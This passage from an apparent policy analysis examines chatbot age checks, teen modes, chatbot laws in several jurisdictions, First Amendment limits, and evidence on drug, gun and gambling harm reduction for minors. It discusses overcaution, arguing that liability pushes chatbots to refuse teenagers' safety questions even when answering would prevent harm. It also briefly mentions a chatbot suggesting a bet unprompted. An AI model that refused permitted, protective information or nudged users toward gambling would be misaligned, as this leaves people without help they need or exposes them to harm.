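Accidental exposure is also less common with chatbots than with feeds. In BMG's survey, 66% of children who had recently seen violent content had come across it while scrolling, and only 8% had searched for it. A chatbot has no feed, and most of its answers follow a question. It can still raise a subject unprompted, for example by suggesting a bet when a boy asks who will win on Saturday.

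### Stopping a determined user and slowing a casual one

Age checks deter casual users, who give up when getting past a check takes more effort than they think it's worth. A determined minor keeps looking and needs only one service that lets them in. Suppose ten services each block a minor 90% of the time. A minor who tries one service has a 10% chance of getting in. If the results are independent, a minor who tries all ten has a 65% chance of getting into at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Better checks on nine of the services would make little difference to the second minor if the tenth had none.

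Britain's tracking study is consistent with this. Half of the children who opened a pornography site never reached one that lacked an age check, but the boy who went to 25 sites kept trying. Peter Malinauskas, the South Australian premier whose plan led to the national rules, defends them on the same grounds, accepting that children will find ways round them but saying in CBS News' *Australia's under-16 social media ban faces compliance challenges* that "they're doing it less than what they otherwise would". The Australian surveys suggest that the reduction in use has so far been small.

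For gambling, the casual user matters more than the determined one. A boy may think of betting only because a match is on, and if ChatGPT won't help him open an account, the impulse may pass before he finds another way. Licensed bookmakers also check ages, so the refusal is a second barrier. A determined boy can find an unlicensed site through a search engine, but the refusal is still useful if it stops several less determined boys from starting.

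For drugs, the determined user often matters more than the casual one. A girl at a party who has already taken alprazolam has a pressing reason to ask, and an age check can only affect what she learns before she drinks. If teen mode refuses to answer and she turns to a forum or a downloaded model, she may get worse advice. The casual user matters more when the question is which drug to try first, because a refusal might be enough to stop them from looking further.

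Some minors get round age checks to find information. In BMG's survey, 23% of children who had used location-changing tools to get past a check were looking for educational or informational content, compared with 6% of those who had posed as someone older.

A minor who gets round ChatGPT's age system to ask one question also loses its other protections, including any alert to his parents.

### What developers can do about it

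OpenAI mainly deals with false birth dates by continuing to predict a user's age after sign-up. After a week, this had not caught Common Sense Media's test accounts, which gave the user's age as 19.

Ofcom has looked at similar systems on four social media services. It compared the number of users each service treated as children with its own estimate of how many children used the service. Some services' numbers were consistently lower than Ofcom's. Part of the gap may come from logged-out users, whom Ofcom counted and the services generally didn't, but Ofcom says some services may have missed a significant proportion of children.

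OpenAI also says it chooses teen mode when it is unsure. A strict version of this policy would treat every new user as a minor until there was good evidence otherwise, which would make false birth dates and second accounts much less useful. Ofcom expects social media services that rely on age prediction to treat new users this way even when they claim to be over 18. The testers' accounts suggest that OpenAI gives more weight to the stated age. If minors made up 10% of sign-ups, a strict default would also restrict about nine adults for every minor, at least until the software had enough evidence to lift the restrictions on the adults.

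Applying the same default to logged-out users inconveniences adults less, because they can log in. Two of the four services told Ofcom that they already keep sensitive content from anyone who is logged out.

To detect a child using an adult's verified account, OpenAI would have to keep predicting the user's age or repeat the age check. Ofcom advises services to consider repeat checks, but either measure would somewhat reduce verified adults' privacy.

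BMG asked children who had got past a check what might put them off in future. Harder checks were the most common answer (44%), followed by the threat of a permanent ban (40%) and a message to their parents (39%), while 12% said nothing would. A ban is a weak threat from a chatbot that works without an account, and OpenAI can message only parents who have linked their account to their child's.

None of these measures reaches a minor who has switched to another service, so the developer can only give minors less reason to leave. Vaishnavi J argues that teenagers judge from the tone of a refusal whether a chatbot is worth confiding in, and that a flat refusal may send them somewhere riskier. A 15-year-old would have less reason to look elsewhere if a teen mode declined to help him buy vodka but still explained why mixing it with alprazolam is dangerous.

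## What does the law require, and can it restrict information as well as sales?

California and New York have passed laws on chatbots, none of which mentions gambling or firearms. Two mention drugs and alcohol, mostly to stop chatbots from encouraging minors to use them. The table shows those laws, as of December 2026, and the nearest equivalents elsewhere.

| Law | Applies from | Age assurance | Crisis protocol | Content limits for minors | Gambling, drugs or weapons |
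|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | No | Yes, for all ages | Sexual content, self-harm | None |
| California, AB 1043 | January 2027 | Age declared on the device | No | None | None |
| California, Adam's Law (SB 1119) | Mostly July 2027 | Yes, or child rules for everyone | Yes | A long list, including romance and flattery | Narcotics and alcohol |
| New York, Article 48 | January 2027 | Yes | In an earlier state law | Twelve "unsafe" features | Drugs and alcohol |
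| Australia, codes on age-restricted material | March 2026 | Yes, for risky services | None specific to chatbots | Sexual content, self-harm, eating disorders, violence | Drugs, in a separate standard for all ages |
| Britain, Online Safety Act | July 2025 for the children's duties | For the most harmful content | Helpline details from large search services | Similar to Australia's, plus harmful substances | Drugs and weapons |
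| European Union, guidelines on minors | July 2025, not binding | Recommended | Links to helplines recommended | Recommended | Gambling, alcohol, tobacco and drugs |

### California's three laws

Most of SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. The law applies to companion chatbots, which *Bill Text* (LegiScan, 2025) defines as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. Bots used only for customer service or productivity are exempt. The law probably covers ChatGPT, because many people talk to it for company.

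SB 243 requires every operator to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users in danger to a crisis service. An operator that knows a user is a minor must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, suggest a break every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexual content. The law does not require operators to find out which users are minors, so an operator that never asks has fewer duties.

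AB 1043 deals with that problem from January 2027. The law, reproduced as passed in GovBuddy's *AB 1043* (2025), requires phones and computers to collect the user's age from whoever sets up the device and send apps one of four age bands: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. The law treats an app's developer as knowing the user's age band. It still relies on a declared age, but the age is entered once on the device instead of in each app.

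If the developer has its own "clear and convincing" information that the signal is wrong, it must not ignore it. This could matter in cases like Common Sense Media's tests, where testers using accounts with a claimed age of 19 told ChatGPT they were 13. One such statement might be a joke, but a week of messages about middle school would be stronger evidence that the signal is wrong.

A second bill, AB 1856, has already amended the law. In a May letter, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital rights group, called the original framework "constitutionally suspect" and opposed extending it. By July, EFF (2026) had dropped its opposition to AB 1856 because the bill no longer forced browsers and websites to use the age signal. So someone who opens ChatGPT in a browser may still send no signal.

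Governor Gavin Newsom signed Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026. A year earlier, he had vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviour (California Legislature, 2025). He feared it would amount to a total ban. Adam's Law instead requires "reasonable measures".

The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) lets operators choose between determining each user's age, starting with the device signal, and giving everyone the protections meant for children. Those protections include default limits of one hour per session and two hours a day, which only a parent can change.

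Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from "encouraging" a child to consume narcotics or alcohol. A warning about mixing alprazolam with alcohol isn't encouragement, so the law leaves room for harm reduction. But a separate provision covers attempts to diagnose or treat a child's health problems. If a girl at a party lists what she has taken and asks whether she is in danger, she is close to asking for a diagnosis. The law doesn't stop a chatbot from telling her to call an ambulance, but a cautious company might train it to say little else.

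The bill covers gambling and guns indirectly, by requiring operators to assess and reduce the risk of "reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm" to children before releasing a chatbot. Betting losses are financial harm, and gunshot wounds are physical harm. Commenting on an April draft in CalChamber's *CalChmaber Led Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026), business groups complained that defining harm was one of the bill's most important and difficult tasks.

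A boy who lost $2,000 betting with his mother's card would clear the law's $1,000 minimum for lawsuits over financial harm, but he would have to show that the operator broke one of several specific duties and that this caused the loss. His best chance is the duty to have safeguards "reasonably related to identified child safety risks". This gives operators a reason not to identify gambling as a risk, because he would find it harder to sue one that never had, although a public prosecutor could still act over the poor risk assessment.

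When a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, California law requires a chatbot's operator to notify a parent whose account is linked, if that is safe, or give the child a quick way to reach a helpline, or both. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, writes that operators will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but the law allows them to offer only the helpline.

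The law also seems to leave a six-month gap. It deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors without setting a date for the deletion, and California laws normally take effect on 1 January. The replacement duties do not start until 1 July 2027. In between, California may have no rule requiring chatbots to remind children to take breaks, though the crisis protocol stays in force.

### New York's stricter version

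Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on 28 October 2026. Engadget's *New York governor signs AI chatbot child safety law* gives a start date six months later, but the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) sets it for 1 January 2027. The law covers almost any chatbot that holds a continuing conversation, except narrow tools such as customer service bots.

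The law bars answers to minors that promote or "facilitate" unlawful drug or alcohol use. *Facilitate* is much broader than California's *encourage*, and might cover telling a 15-year-old who plans to drink how long alprazolam stays in the body. The law has no exception for harm reduction, so a cautious company might refuse to answer.

New York accepts a user's word about their age only if they claim to be a minor. Operators must withhold the twelve features from everyone else too, until they have determined by an acceptable method that the user is an adult. It is unclear whether OpenAI's age prediction qualifies. An acceptable method must reasonably guard against circumvention, which would be hard to argue for a system that left Common Sense Media's accounts in the adult category for a week.

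Operators must also delete the information they collect for an age check immediately after the check, so Persona's current seven-day limit looks too long. Matt Schruers, who runs a technology trade association, says some laws create a broader conflict by demanding age verification while restricting the data that companies could use for it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

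Another New York provision may make minors less safe. It bars a chatbot from using information about a minor's mental health that it learned in an earlier session or more than 12 hours before. OpenAI keeps safety summaries, which are notes on earlier conversations, so that its chatbot can use such information. California exempts information needed for a child's safety from its limits on memory, but New York's text has no such exemption. Unless the attorney general's regulations add one, OpenAI may have to switch the summaries off for New York teenagers.

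New York's law on chatbot behavior with children bans flattery and personal opinions, among other things, without defining either. Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* quotes Justine Gluck of the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum asking "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, so companies have good reason to read the vague parts broadly.

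### Australia, Britain and the European Union

Australia's codes have covered AI companions since 9 March 2026, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million. Services at high risk of producing sexual, violent or self-harm material must use age assurance to keep it from children. The closest thing to a gambling rule is in Australia's classification scheme. Since 2024 the scheme has rated computer games that simulate gambling as adults-only, but that rating does not cover an explanation of betting odds.

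Britain's Online Safety Act addresses drugs and firearms but not gambling. Services must protect children from content that encourages them to take a harmful substance, or a harmful amount of any substance. The Act also lists drug and firearm offences, so an illegal offer to sell a gun counts as illegal content for users of any age.

It is less clear which chatbots the Act covers. The Act applies to services where users share content with each other, to search services and to publishers of pornography. Ofcom treats a chatbot that searches several websites as a search service, but one that only talks privately to one person may fall outside the Act. In February 2026, the government promised to extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots. This change would not by itself extend the duties that protect children from legal but harmful material.

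The European Commission's guidelines are the only text in the table that mentions gambling. They recommend age verification where a platform gives access to gambling content or sells alcohol, tobacco or drugs. They apply to platforms that spread information to the public, so they fit Meta AI inside Instagram better than a private conversation with ChatGPT.

The EU's AI Act has a rule that covers adults as well as minors. Since February 2025, it has banned AI that exploits a person's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that pushed bets on a man in heavy debt might break this rule. The ban doesn't mention addiction, so a gambling addict with money would have a weaker claim.

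### Congress has not passed a law

No comprehensive federal law on AI existed at the start of December 2026, and none of the bills on children and chatbots had passed. These included the SAFE KIDS Act, which Ripon Advance reported in June in *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026), and the CHATBOT Act, which Mullin (2026) objects to in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*.

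Ambrose (2026) reports in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that state legislators had nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August. She thinks many of the bills copy ineffective ideas from social media law, including age verification and content restrictions, and she prefers transparency and better parental controls.

The Trump administration wants to override state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the main attempts so far as an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency. None of these is a statute. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would leave state protections for minors in place.

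### When may a state keep speech from minors?

The First Amendment limits how American governments can restrict speech, and it protects minors as well as adults. If a law restricts speech because of its subject, courts usually apply *strict scrutiny*. The state must show that the law has a compelling reason and is narrowly tailored to it, and most laws fail. *Intermediate scrutiny* is easier to pass because it requires only an important reason and a reasonable fit between the law and that reason.

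In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling or renting violent video games to minors. Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion for the majority took these steps:

1. Video games are speech, like books and films.
2. A state may keep some sexual material from minors that adults can see. America has no similar tradition for violence, and Scalia pointed to the gruesome endings in Grimm's fairy tales.
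3. Strict scrutiny therefore applied, and California had to show that violent games harm children. Its studies found a correlation, not a cause, and the effects were small and much like those of cartoons.
4. The law also fitted its purpose badly. It ignored other violent media, and it restricted children whose parents didn't mind the games.

Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the result because he found the law too vague. But he also warned against assuming that a new, interactive medium is just like a book, and a state defending a chatbot law would surely quote that warning.

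In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), by contrast, the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law requiring age verification on websites where more than a third of the material was sexual and harmful to minors. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that minors have no right to such material, so the state may demand proof of age to keep it from them. He considered the burden on adults incidental, so the law had to satisfy only intermediate scrutiny.

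The two decisions are consistent. *Paxton* lets a state enforce limits on speech that it may lawfully keep from minors, and *Brown* restricts which speech that includes. Betting odds and advice on gun storage are not sexual material, so *Paxton* gives a state little support for keeping them from minors.

The closest case on guns is *Junior Sports Magazines v. Bonta*, which the federal appeals court for California and other western states decided in 2023. The publisher of a youth shooting magazine challenged a California law that barred the gun industry from advertising firearms in ways attractive to minors. The court applied a form of intermediate scrutiny because advertising gets less protection than other speech, but the law still failed that test. Minors in California can lawfully shoot under adult supervision, and the state had no real evidence that the advertisements led them to commit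 crimes with guns.

### Could a state stop chatbots from discussing guns or betting?

If a state barred chatbots from giving anyone under 18 information about firearms or sports betting, a court would probably strike the law down. The law would single out two subjects, so the court would probably apply strict scrutiny. The state would need evidence that chatbots' explanations cause harm, not just that teenagers who ask about betting also bet. It would also have to explain why a 15-year-old could read the odds in a newspaper but not ask a chatbot what they mean, and why a young hunter couldn't ask one how to lock up a rifle.

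A narrower law would have a much better chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge, because the amendment doesn't protect speech that is integral to a crime, such as an offer to sell illegal goods. A state could more safely bar a chatbot from helping a minor open a betting account in his brother's name or find a gun dealer who skips the legal checks. The narrow reading of OpenAI's teen rules depends on the same distinction between helping a minor get access and giving information.

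Advertising falls between sales and information. The decision in *Junior Sports Magazines*, on California's ban on gun advertisements, relied partly on the fact that minors may lawfully use guns. Minors generally can't bet with a licensed bookmaker, and the First Amendment doesn't protect advertisements for illegal transactions. A ban on promoting bookmakers to 15-year-olds is therefore easier to defend than California's ban. It could cover a chatbot's paid recommendation of a bookmaker, but it would not cover an unpaid explanation of a point spread.

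A Texas ruling is directly relevant to New York's drug and alcohol provision, which has similar wording. A 2023 Texas law required social media platforms to shield minors from content that "promotes, glorifies, or facilitates" harms such as suicide and substance abuse. In August 2024, Robert Pitman, a federal trial judge, blocked that requirement. He found that it restricted speech by subject, probably failed strict scrutiny and used vague terms. New York's provision covers a company's own product rather than other people's posts, which may help the state defend it, but the word "facilitate" is no clearer there.

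Courts have been more willing to allow rules about how a product works. In September 2025, the appeals court that decided *Junior Sports Magazines* left most of California's law on addictive social media feeds in force. The time limits and memory settings in Adam's Law look more like those rules than like a ban on a subject. But the Supreme Court has sent mixed signals on minors. In August 2025, it let Mississippi enforce a law requiring age checks and parental consent for social media during a legal challenge, though Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional.

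A state could also argue that a chatbot's answers aren't speech, because no person chose the words. In May 2025, in a lawsuit brought by Megan Garcia, whose son had died by suicide, federal judge Anne Conway in Florida said she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that Character.AI's output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the point. Even if a chatbot has no rights, its users have a right to receive information, and that argument may matter more when a user asks a factual question.

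### Why a company can refuse what a state can't ban

The First Amendment restricts governments, not private companies, so a 16-year-old has no constitutional complaint if ChatGPT refuses to explain a point spread of "−6.5". The company may have a constitutional right to refuse. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as protected expression, and a developer could argue the same about its chatbot's answers.

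This makes a company's rules easier to adopt than a law and harder to challenge. A state must produce evidence in court before it restricts a subject, while OpenAI can restrict the same subject overnight, for 100 million minors, without showing that the restriction helps anyone. But OpenAI's rule binds only its own users, who can switch to another chatbot, whereas a state's ban would cover every chatbot in its jurisdiction.

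The distinction weakens if officials pressure a company into the refusal. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission wrote to book distributors about titles it thought unfit for readers under 18 and hinted at prosecution. The Supreme Court held that this was censorship, although the commission had no power to ban a book. An attorney general who threatened to sue OpenAI unless it stopped discussing guns with teenagers could violate the same rule. A lawsuit over actual harm or false promises is different, even if the company responds by refusing more questions.

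### How lawsuits go further than statutes

Companies can be sued over conduct that no statute mentions, because a family can argue that a reasonable company would have designed its product differently. The Raines make that kind of claim against OpenAI. Built In reports that Garcia sued Character.AI and Google for failing to notify her or offer help when her son expressed thoughts of suicide. American law protects websites from most lawsuits over what other people post, but that protection may not apply to chatbots because they generate their own answers.

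Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has also prevented companies that develop or use AI from escaping liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to EPIC, a privacy group.

Liability gives companies a reason to refuse questions even when answering would prevent more harm, because harm from a refusal is less likely to lead to a lawsuit. Suppose, hypothetically, that frank answers to a million teenagers' questions about drugs would prevent ten overdoses and contribute to two. Refusing every question would result in eight more overdoses overall. But the company could face two lawsuits for answering and perhaps none for refusing, because the families of the ten teenagers who overdosed without an answer would never know that one might have helped.

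Laws that penalize operators for leaving out safety information can correct some of this. Under Adam's Law, a child harmed because an operator had no proper crisis protocol can sue, so omitting a helpline is also a legal risk. Operators have no comparable duty to warn users about combining sedatives with alcohol or about a betting problem.

Penalties can also add up, because Adam's Law allows up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation. In the earlier example of a million accounts, the software missed 12,000 minors. If an operator's negligence denied all of them the law's protections, the maximum penalty would be $60 million. An operator that relied properly on a false age signal from a phone would have a good defence, which gives companies a reason to prefer that signal to their own predictions.

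The FTC began its inquiry on 11 September 2025, ordering seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Character.AI, to explain how they test chatbots for harm to minors, enforce age limits and inform parents. The agency was using its power to study an industry and did not accuse any company of breaking the law, but it can use what it learns in later cases. Altman published his statement on teen safety five days later, on the day Matthew Raine testified to a Senate committee. OpenAI was facing the Raines' lawsuit, the inquiry and the hearing at once, so it is impossible to tell which mattered most, but none of them was a statute that required age prediction.

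In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT hurt children and that the company deceived adults. A deception claim holds a company to its public promises. For example, OpenAI says it uses teen mode when it is unsure of someone's age, and a state could try to prove that it doesn't. If a company has never said exactly what its chatbot tells teenagers about betting, a state has no promise to enforce, so the company's lawyers have a reason to keep its published rules on age-restricted goods vague.

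## Does withholding information protect minors?

A rule that withholds information from minors can be lawful without making any teenager safer. Whether it protects a 15-year-old depends on how he would use the answer and what he would do without it.

The argument for giving minors different answers has four premises:

1. On average, teenagers differ from adults in impulse control, perception of risk and susceptibility to peers.
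2. The same answer is therefore more likely to lead a teenager into harm.
3. Withholding the answer reduces that harm.
4. Adults have a stronger claim than minors to decide which risks to take.

If all four claims are true, a chatbot should tell adults some things it withholds from minors. Research supports the claim about development fairly well, and most legal systems accept the claim about adults. The claim that withholding reduces harm is the weakest, because a teenager who gets no answer from ChatGPT may find a worse one elsewhere or miss a warning they needed.

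### What changes between 13 and 25

Psychologists often explain teenage risk-taking with the dual systems model, in which the brain systems behind reward-seeking mature earlier than those behind impulse control. *Adolescent Brain Development and Progressive Legal Responsibility in the Latin American Context* describes a study of 5,404 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries. Sensation-seeking declined in adulthood, while impulse control, thinking ahead and resistance to peer influence increased. Logical reasoning and memory reach adult levels sooner, at about 16.

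A 16-year-old who reads a warning at home about mixing alcohol with alprazolam can probably understand it as well as an adult can. At a party, with friends watching, he is less likely to follow it. This is a reason to refuse to help him drink, but not to withhold the warning.

These are also averages. *Neurodevelopmental justice*, a 2026 paper on criminal responsibility in Puerto Rico, notes that individuals vary widely and that differences in brain maturity don't translate directly into behaviour.

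The American Psychological Association (APA) report *Artificial Intelligence and Adolescent Well-being*, published in June 2025, treats adolescence as lasting from about age 10 to 25, so ChatGPT's adult category includes many people whom the APA considers adolescents. According to the UNC School of Education's *Espelage joins APA advisory panel on report calling for guardrails, education* (2025), the APA wants developers to protect young people from exploitation, manipulation and the erosion of real-world relationships. The APA calls for special safeguards in adolescence but warns that age is not a foolproof marker of maturity.

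*How AI Can Impact Adolescent Well-Being* (Gallagher, 2025) reports that the APA also warns that young people may trust AI characters too much, especially those that act like friends or mentors. If so, a chatbot's casual "you'll be fine" could do more damage than the same words on a forum. But a teenager who trusts the chatbot may also take its warnings more seriously.

### Drugs: do warnings encourage use?

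One fear about harm reduction is that teaching teenagers to take drugs more safely makes drug-taking seem acceptable. *A universal harm-minimisation approach to preventing psychostimulant and cannabis use in adolescents* (Vogl, Newton and colleagues, 2014) reports a trial of a six-lesson course in 21 independent and Catholic schools in Sydney. The researchers randomly assigned schools to teach the course or keep their usual health classes. The 1,734 pupils were about 15. The lessons covered mixing drugs, withdrawal, first aid and calling an ambulance.

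On a 15-question test about cannabis, the average score rose from 8.7 to 10.8 among students who took the course and from 8.8 to 9.3 among those in the usual classes. Ten months later, the averages were 10.4 with the course and 9.5 without it. The course reduced ecstasy uptake in the short term, and girls who took it used cannabis less often than girls in the usual classes. Methamphetamine use did not change.

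The trial provides weaker evidence about the pupils at most risk. Only 56% answered the final survey, and 22% of those who dropped out after the first survey had tried cannabis, compared with 10% of those who stayed. Pupils in the usual classes also had more favourable attitudes to drugs from the start. Those classes included drug education, so the trial compared two kinds of teaching and didn't test the effect of giving pupils no information. Still, one of its main findings was no increase in drug use among pupils who learned how to reduce the dangers.

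The evidence on alcohol is somewhat better. Vogl and colleagues report that an earlier course in the same series, for 13- and 14-year-olds, reduced average alcohol consumption, excessive drinking and alcohol-related harm. The 2024 review *Facilitators of and obstacles to practitioners’ adoption of harm reduction* cites British and Canadian school programmes with good results, but notes that most research on young people concerns alcohol and little covers cannabis. However, a review of 18 programme evaluations, included in the 2016 overview *Interventions for Adolescent Substance Abuse*, found the evidence on school programmes mixed and inconclusive.

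*Education Improves Perceived Control but Not Risk Identification in Adolescents Regarding Fentanyl* (2025) reports a survey of students in rural Texas. Those who had received fentanyl education were more likely to feel in control around drugs, but no more likely to feel able to take precautions or to intend to avoid fentanyl. The survey can't show that the lessons caused the confidence, but teenagers who feel safer without being more careful may be in greater danger.

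These studies mostly measure whether teenagers use drugs, which misses part of the value of a warning. In *Addressing adolescent substance use with a public health prevention framework* (2022), Winer, Yule and colleagues argue for harm reduction because prevention for adolescents has focused on stopping them from starting. The CDC, the American public health agency, says in *Characteristics of Alcohol, Marijuana, and Other Drug Use Among Persons Aged 13–18* (2024) that harm-reduction education could discourage teenagers from using drugs alone and teach them to recognise and respond to a friend's overdose. A trial of 1,734 pupils is far too small to show whether such education prevents deaths.

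A chatbot that refuses to discuss drugs with minors would withhold this advice. It would also give up an advantage over classroom lessons, because a teenager who asks about tonight's party is raising a subject from his own life. Fischer (2022), in *School-based harm reduction with adolescents*, cites research that attributes the failure of some drug education to lessons that had little to do with pupils' lives.

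### Firearms: storage is not acquisition

A chatbot can explain how to store a gun without helping anyone get one, and evidence on gun laws supports treating the two kinds of request differently. RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) reports that child-access-prevention laws, which hold adults responsible for leaving guns within children's reach, reduce firearm homicides and self-injuries among young people. A minimum purchase age of 21 also appears to reduce youth suicide.

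RAND (2026) has since published a fifth edition of its review, covering 207 studies. The news site We Are The Mighty reports that child-access laws had the strongest and most consistent effects of any policy reviewed. The research examined laws rather than chatbot conversations, but it is still a good reason for a chatbot to explain safe storage to anyone who asks and to refuse to help a minor get a gun.

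Teenagers may know more than their parents about whether a gun is secure. In *Parent and Adolescent Reports of Adolescent Access to Household Firearms*, Salhi, Azrael and Miller (2021) surveyed 280 pairs of parents and teenagers aged 13 to 17 in American homes with guns. They asked the teenagers how long it would take them to get and load a gun.

| Homes | Under five minutes | Within an hour |
|---|---|---|
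| All homes with guns | 34% | 51% |
| Every gun locked | 24% | 35% |
| At least one gun unlocked | 45% | 67% |
| Parent believed the teenager had no access | 22% | 37% |

The sample is small, so the true figure for quick access in homes where every gun is locked could be anywhere from 12% to 35%. But some teenagers can evidently get to locked guns. If ChatGPT refuses to discuss gun storage with them, it withholds advice from the people best placed to tell a parent that the lock doesn't keep them out.

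Some minors may be present when a gun accident happens. *Unintentional Firearm Injury Deaths Among Children and Adolescents Aged 0–17 Years* (Wilson, Mintz and colleagues, 2023) found that about half of these deaths happened at the child's home. Most often, someone was playing with the gun or showing it to another person. The guns were often loaded and unlocked, and commonly came from nightstands and other sleeping areas.

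There is some evidence that safety information changes what children do. Ohio State News' *Study finds how to reduce risk of kids playing with a found gun* describes a trial in which 226 children aged 8 to 12 played in a room where researchers had hidden two disabled handguns. According to *Safety Videos Might Make Kids More Careful Around Guns, Study Suggests*, 34% of the children who had watched a gun safety video told an adult about the guns, compared with 11% of the others. Schwebel (2025), in *Evaluation of ShootSafe, an Interactive, Sequential Website to Teach Youths Firearms Safety*, found that children aged 10 to 12 who used a safety website still behaved more safely in simulated hunting four months later. All these children were too young to use ChatGPT, and teenagers may respond differently.

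### Gambling: does understanding the odds help?

Teenagers gamble partly because they misunderstand randomness and believe they have some control over the result, according to *Gamble game*, a 2026 paper on a classroom board game. Advertising reinforces these beliefs. Teaching the odds seems to correct mistaken beliefs, but the evidence that it changes behaviour is much weaker.

Lloret-Irles and Cabrera-Perona (2026), in *Efficacy of the School Gambling Prevention Program “What’s at stake?”*, summarise eight earlier reviews. In one, all 19 studies reported better knowledge or beliefs, but only nine measured behaviour, and five of those found a significant effect. A more favourable review, *Preventive Gambling Programs for Adolescents and Young Adults* (2023), found generally good results on the frequency and severity of gambling across 32 studies, but called for more rigorous methods. A third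 found larger effects from programmes that taught social skills, though the evidence was of very low quality. That would fit the developmental research, because a boy who understands the odds may still bet when his friends do.

Lloret-Irles and Cabrera-Perona's trial of a four-session course involved 6,308 Spanish pupils with an average age of 15. One session covered probability and the illusion of control. A week after the course ended, intention to gamble had fallen by 0.12 points more on a seven-point scale among pupils who took it than in the comparison group.

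In the trial, the share of all surveyed pupils in the course group classified as at-risk or problem gamblers barely changed, falling from 4.8% to 4.6% (243 to 199 pupils). Among those who answered the questions about gambling problems, the share fell from 34.8% to 12.8%, but this larger fall is misleading because the number of pupils answering rose from 699 to 1,554. The researchers also warn against reading it as a change in behaviour, because the questions cover the previous 12 months. The trial lost nearly half its comparison group, and too few pupils remained for a useful six-month follow-up.

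Lloret-Irles and Cabrera-Perona cite research linking early gambling to a higher risk of addictive behaviour in adulthood. Personality may explain some of this link. *Help Me Control My Impulses!* (2023) notes that impulsive teenagers are more likely to gamble, and they might develop problems whatever age they started. Even so, the link is a good reason not to help a 15-year-old open a betting account.

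A user's age is a much weaker reason to refuse to explain what "−6.5" means in a point spread than to refuse to take their bets or show them gambling advertisements. A chatbot that refused would also withhold the break-even rate, the share of bets a bettor must win to avoid losing money, and knowing that rate might put a teenager off betting.

### Is age a good stand-in for vulnerability?

Even with perfect age checks, an age rule would wrongly restrict an emotionally stable 17-year-old who wants to understand gambling odds and fail to restrict a 40-year-old with a gambling addiction.

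Suppose, using invented rates, that a service has a million users, 10% of them minors, and that frank betting advice would harm 8% of the minors and 2% of the adults. The advice would harm 8,000 minors and 18,000 adults. Minors are four times as likely to be harmed, but adults outnumber them nine to one. A rule that withheld the advice from every minor would protect the 8,000, but it would also restrict 92,000 minors who didn't need protection and do nothing for the 18,000 adults, who are 69% of the people at risk.

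The best reply is that age is easier and less intrusive to check than a person's state of mind. One document can prove a person's age, but software that looks for addiction has to search their conversations. It may also wrongly label them an addict, with no obvious way for them to appeal.

This reply works well for a declared age or a signal from a phone, but less well for OpenAI's age prediction, which also draws on what users discuss.

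The case for withholding help from minors depends on what is withheld. A chatbot can reasonably refuse to help a minor buy alcohol or open a betting account because the law already sets a minimum age for both. Even a mature 17-year-old loses no help with anything he could legally do. But his age is a poor reason to withhold an explanation he could find in a library.

The developer can address the 40-year-old's addiction without building a secret profile of him. If he mentions a gambling problem and later asks for tips in the same conversation, the chatbot can take that into account. This won't help people who never mention their problem, but it intrudes much less than scanning every user for signs of addiction.

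### A teen mode, adults only, or no age gates?

OpenAI says teenagers should have access to ChatGPT with stronger protection, and should get safer alternatives when a conversation becomes risky. It says its approach prioritises prevention, transparency and early intervention. The APA reviewed an early draft of OpenAI's rules for teenagers. Its chief executive, Arthur Evans, encourages developers "to take a more protective approach for younger users" and wants trusted adults to supervise and discuss young people's use of AI.

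The strongest argument for a teen mode is that many teenagers will use chatbots anyway, and a teen mode can give them warnings suited to their age. But this depends on the teen mode working, and Common Sense Media's tests found serious gaps.

Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to limit ChatGPT to adults until the company can show that its protections work. This demand puts the burden of proof on the company, as regulators do with new medicines, so that teenagers don't bear the risk while OpenAI fixes its mistakes. Fowler, writing about the organisation's tests, argues that the marketing of ChatGPT for Teens may give parents false confidence.

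But an adults-only rule needs reliable age checks, and the same tests suggest OpenAI's are unreliable. Fowler wants OpenAI to identify teenagers much faster or require stronger checks before giving anyone access. Without better checks, teenagers would have the same reason to lie about their age to an adults-only ChatGPT as they have with Claude.

Civil liberties groups object to stronger age checks. The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposes laws requiring people to prove their age online because they threaten anonymity, expose personal data and shut out adults without accepted documents. It also defends young people's right to information. The American Civil Liberties Union helped represent the websites that challenged Texas's age-verification law in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, arguing that the law burdened adults' access to lawful speech.

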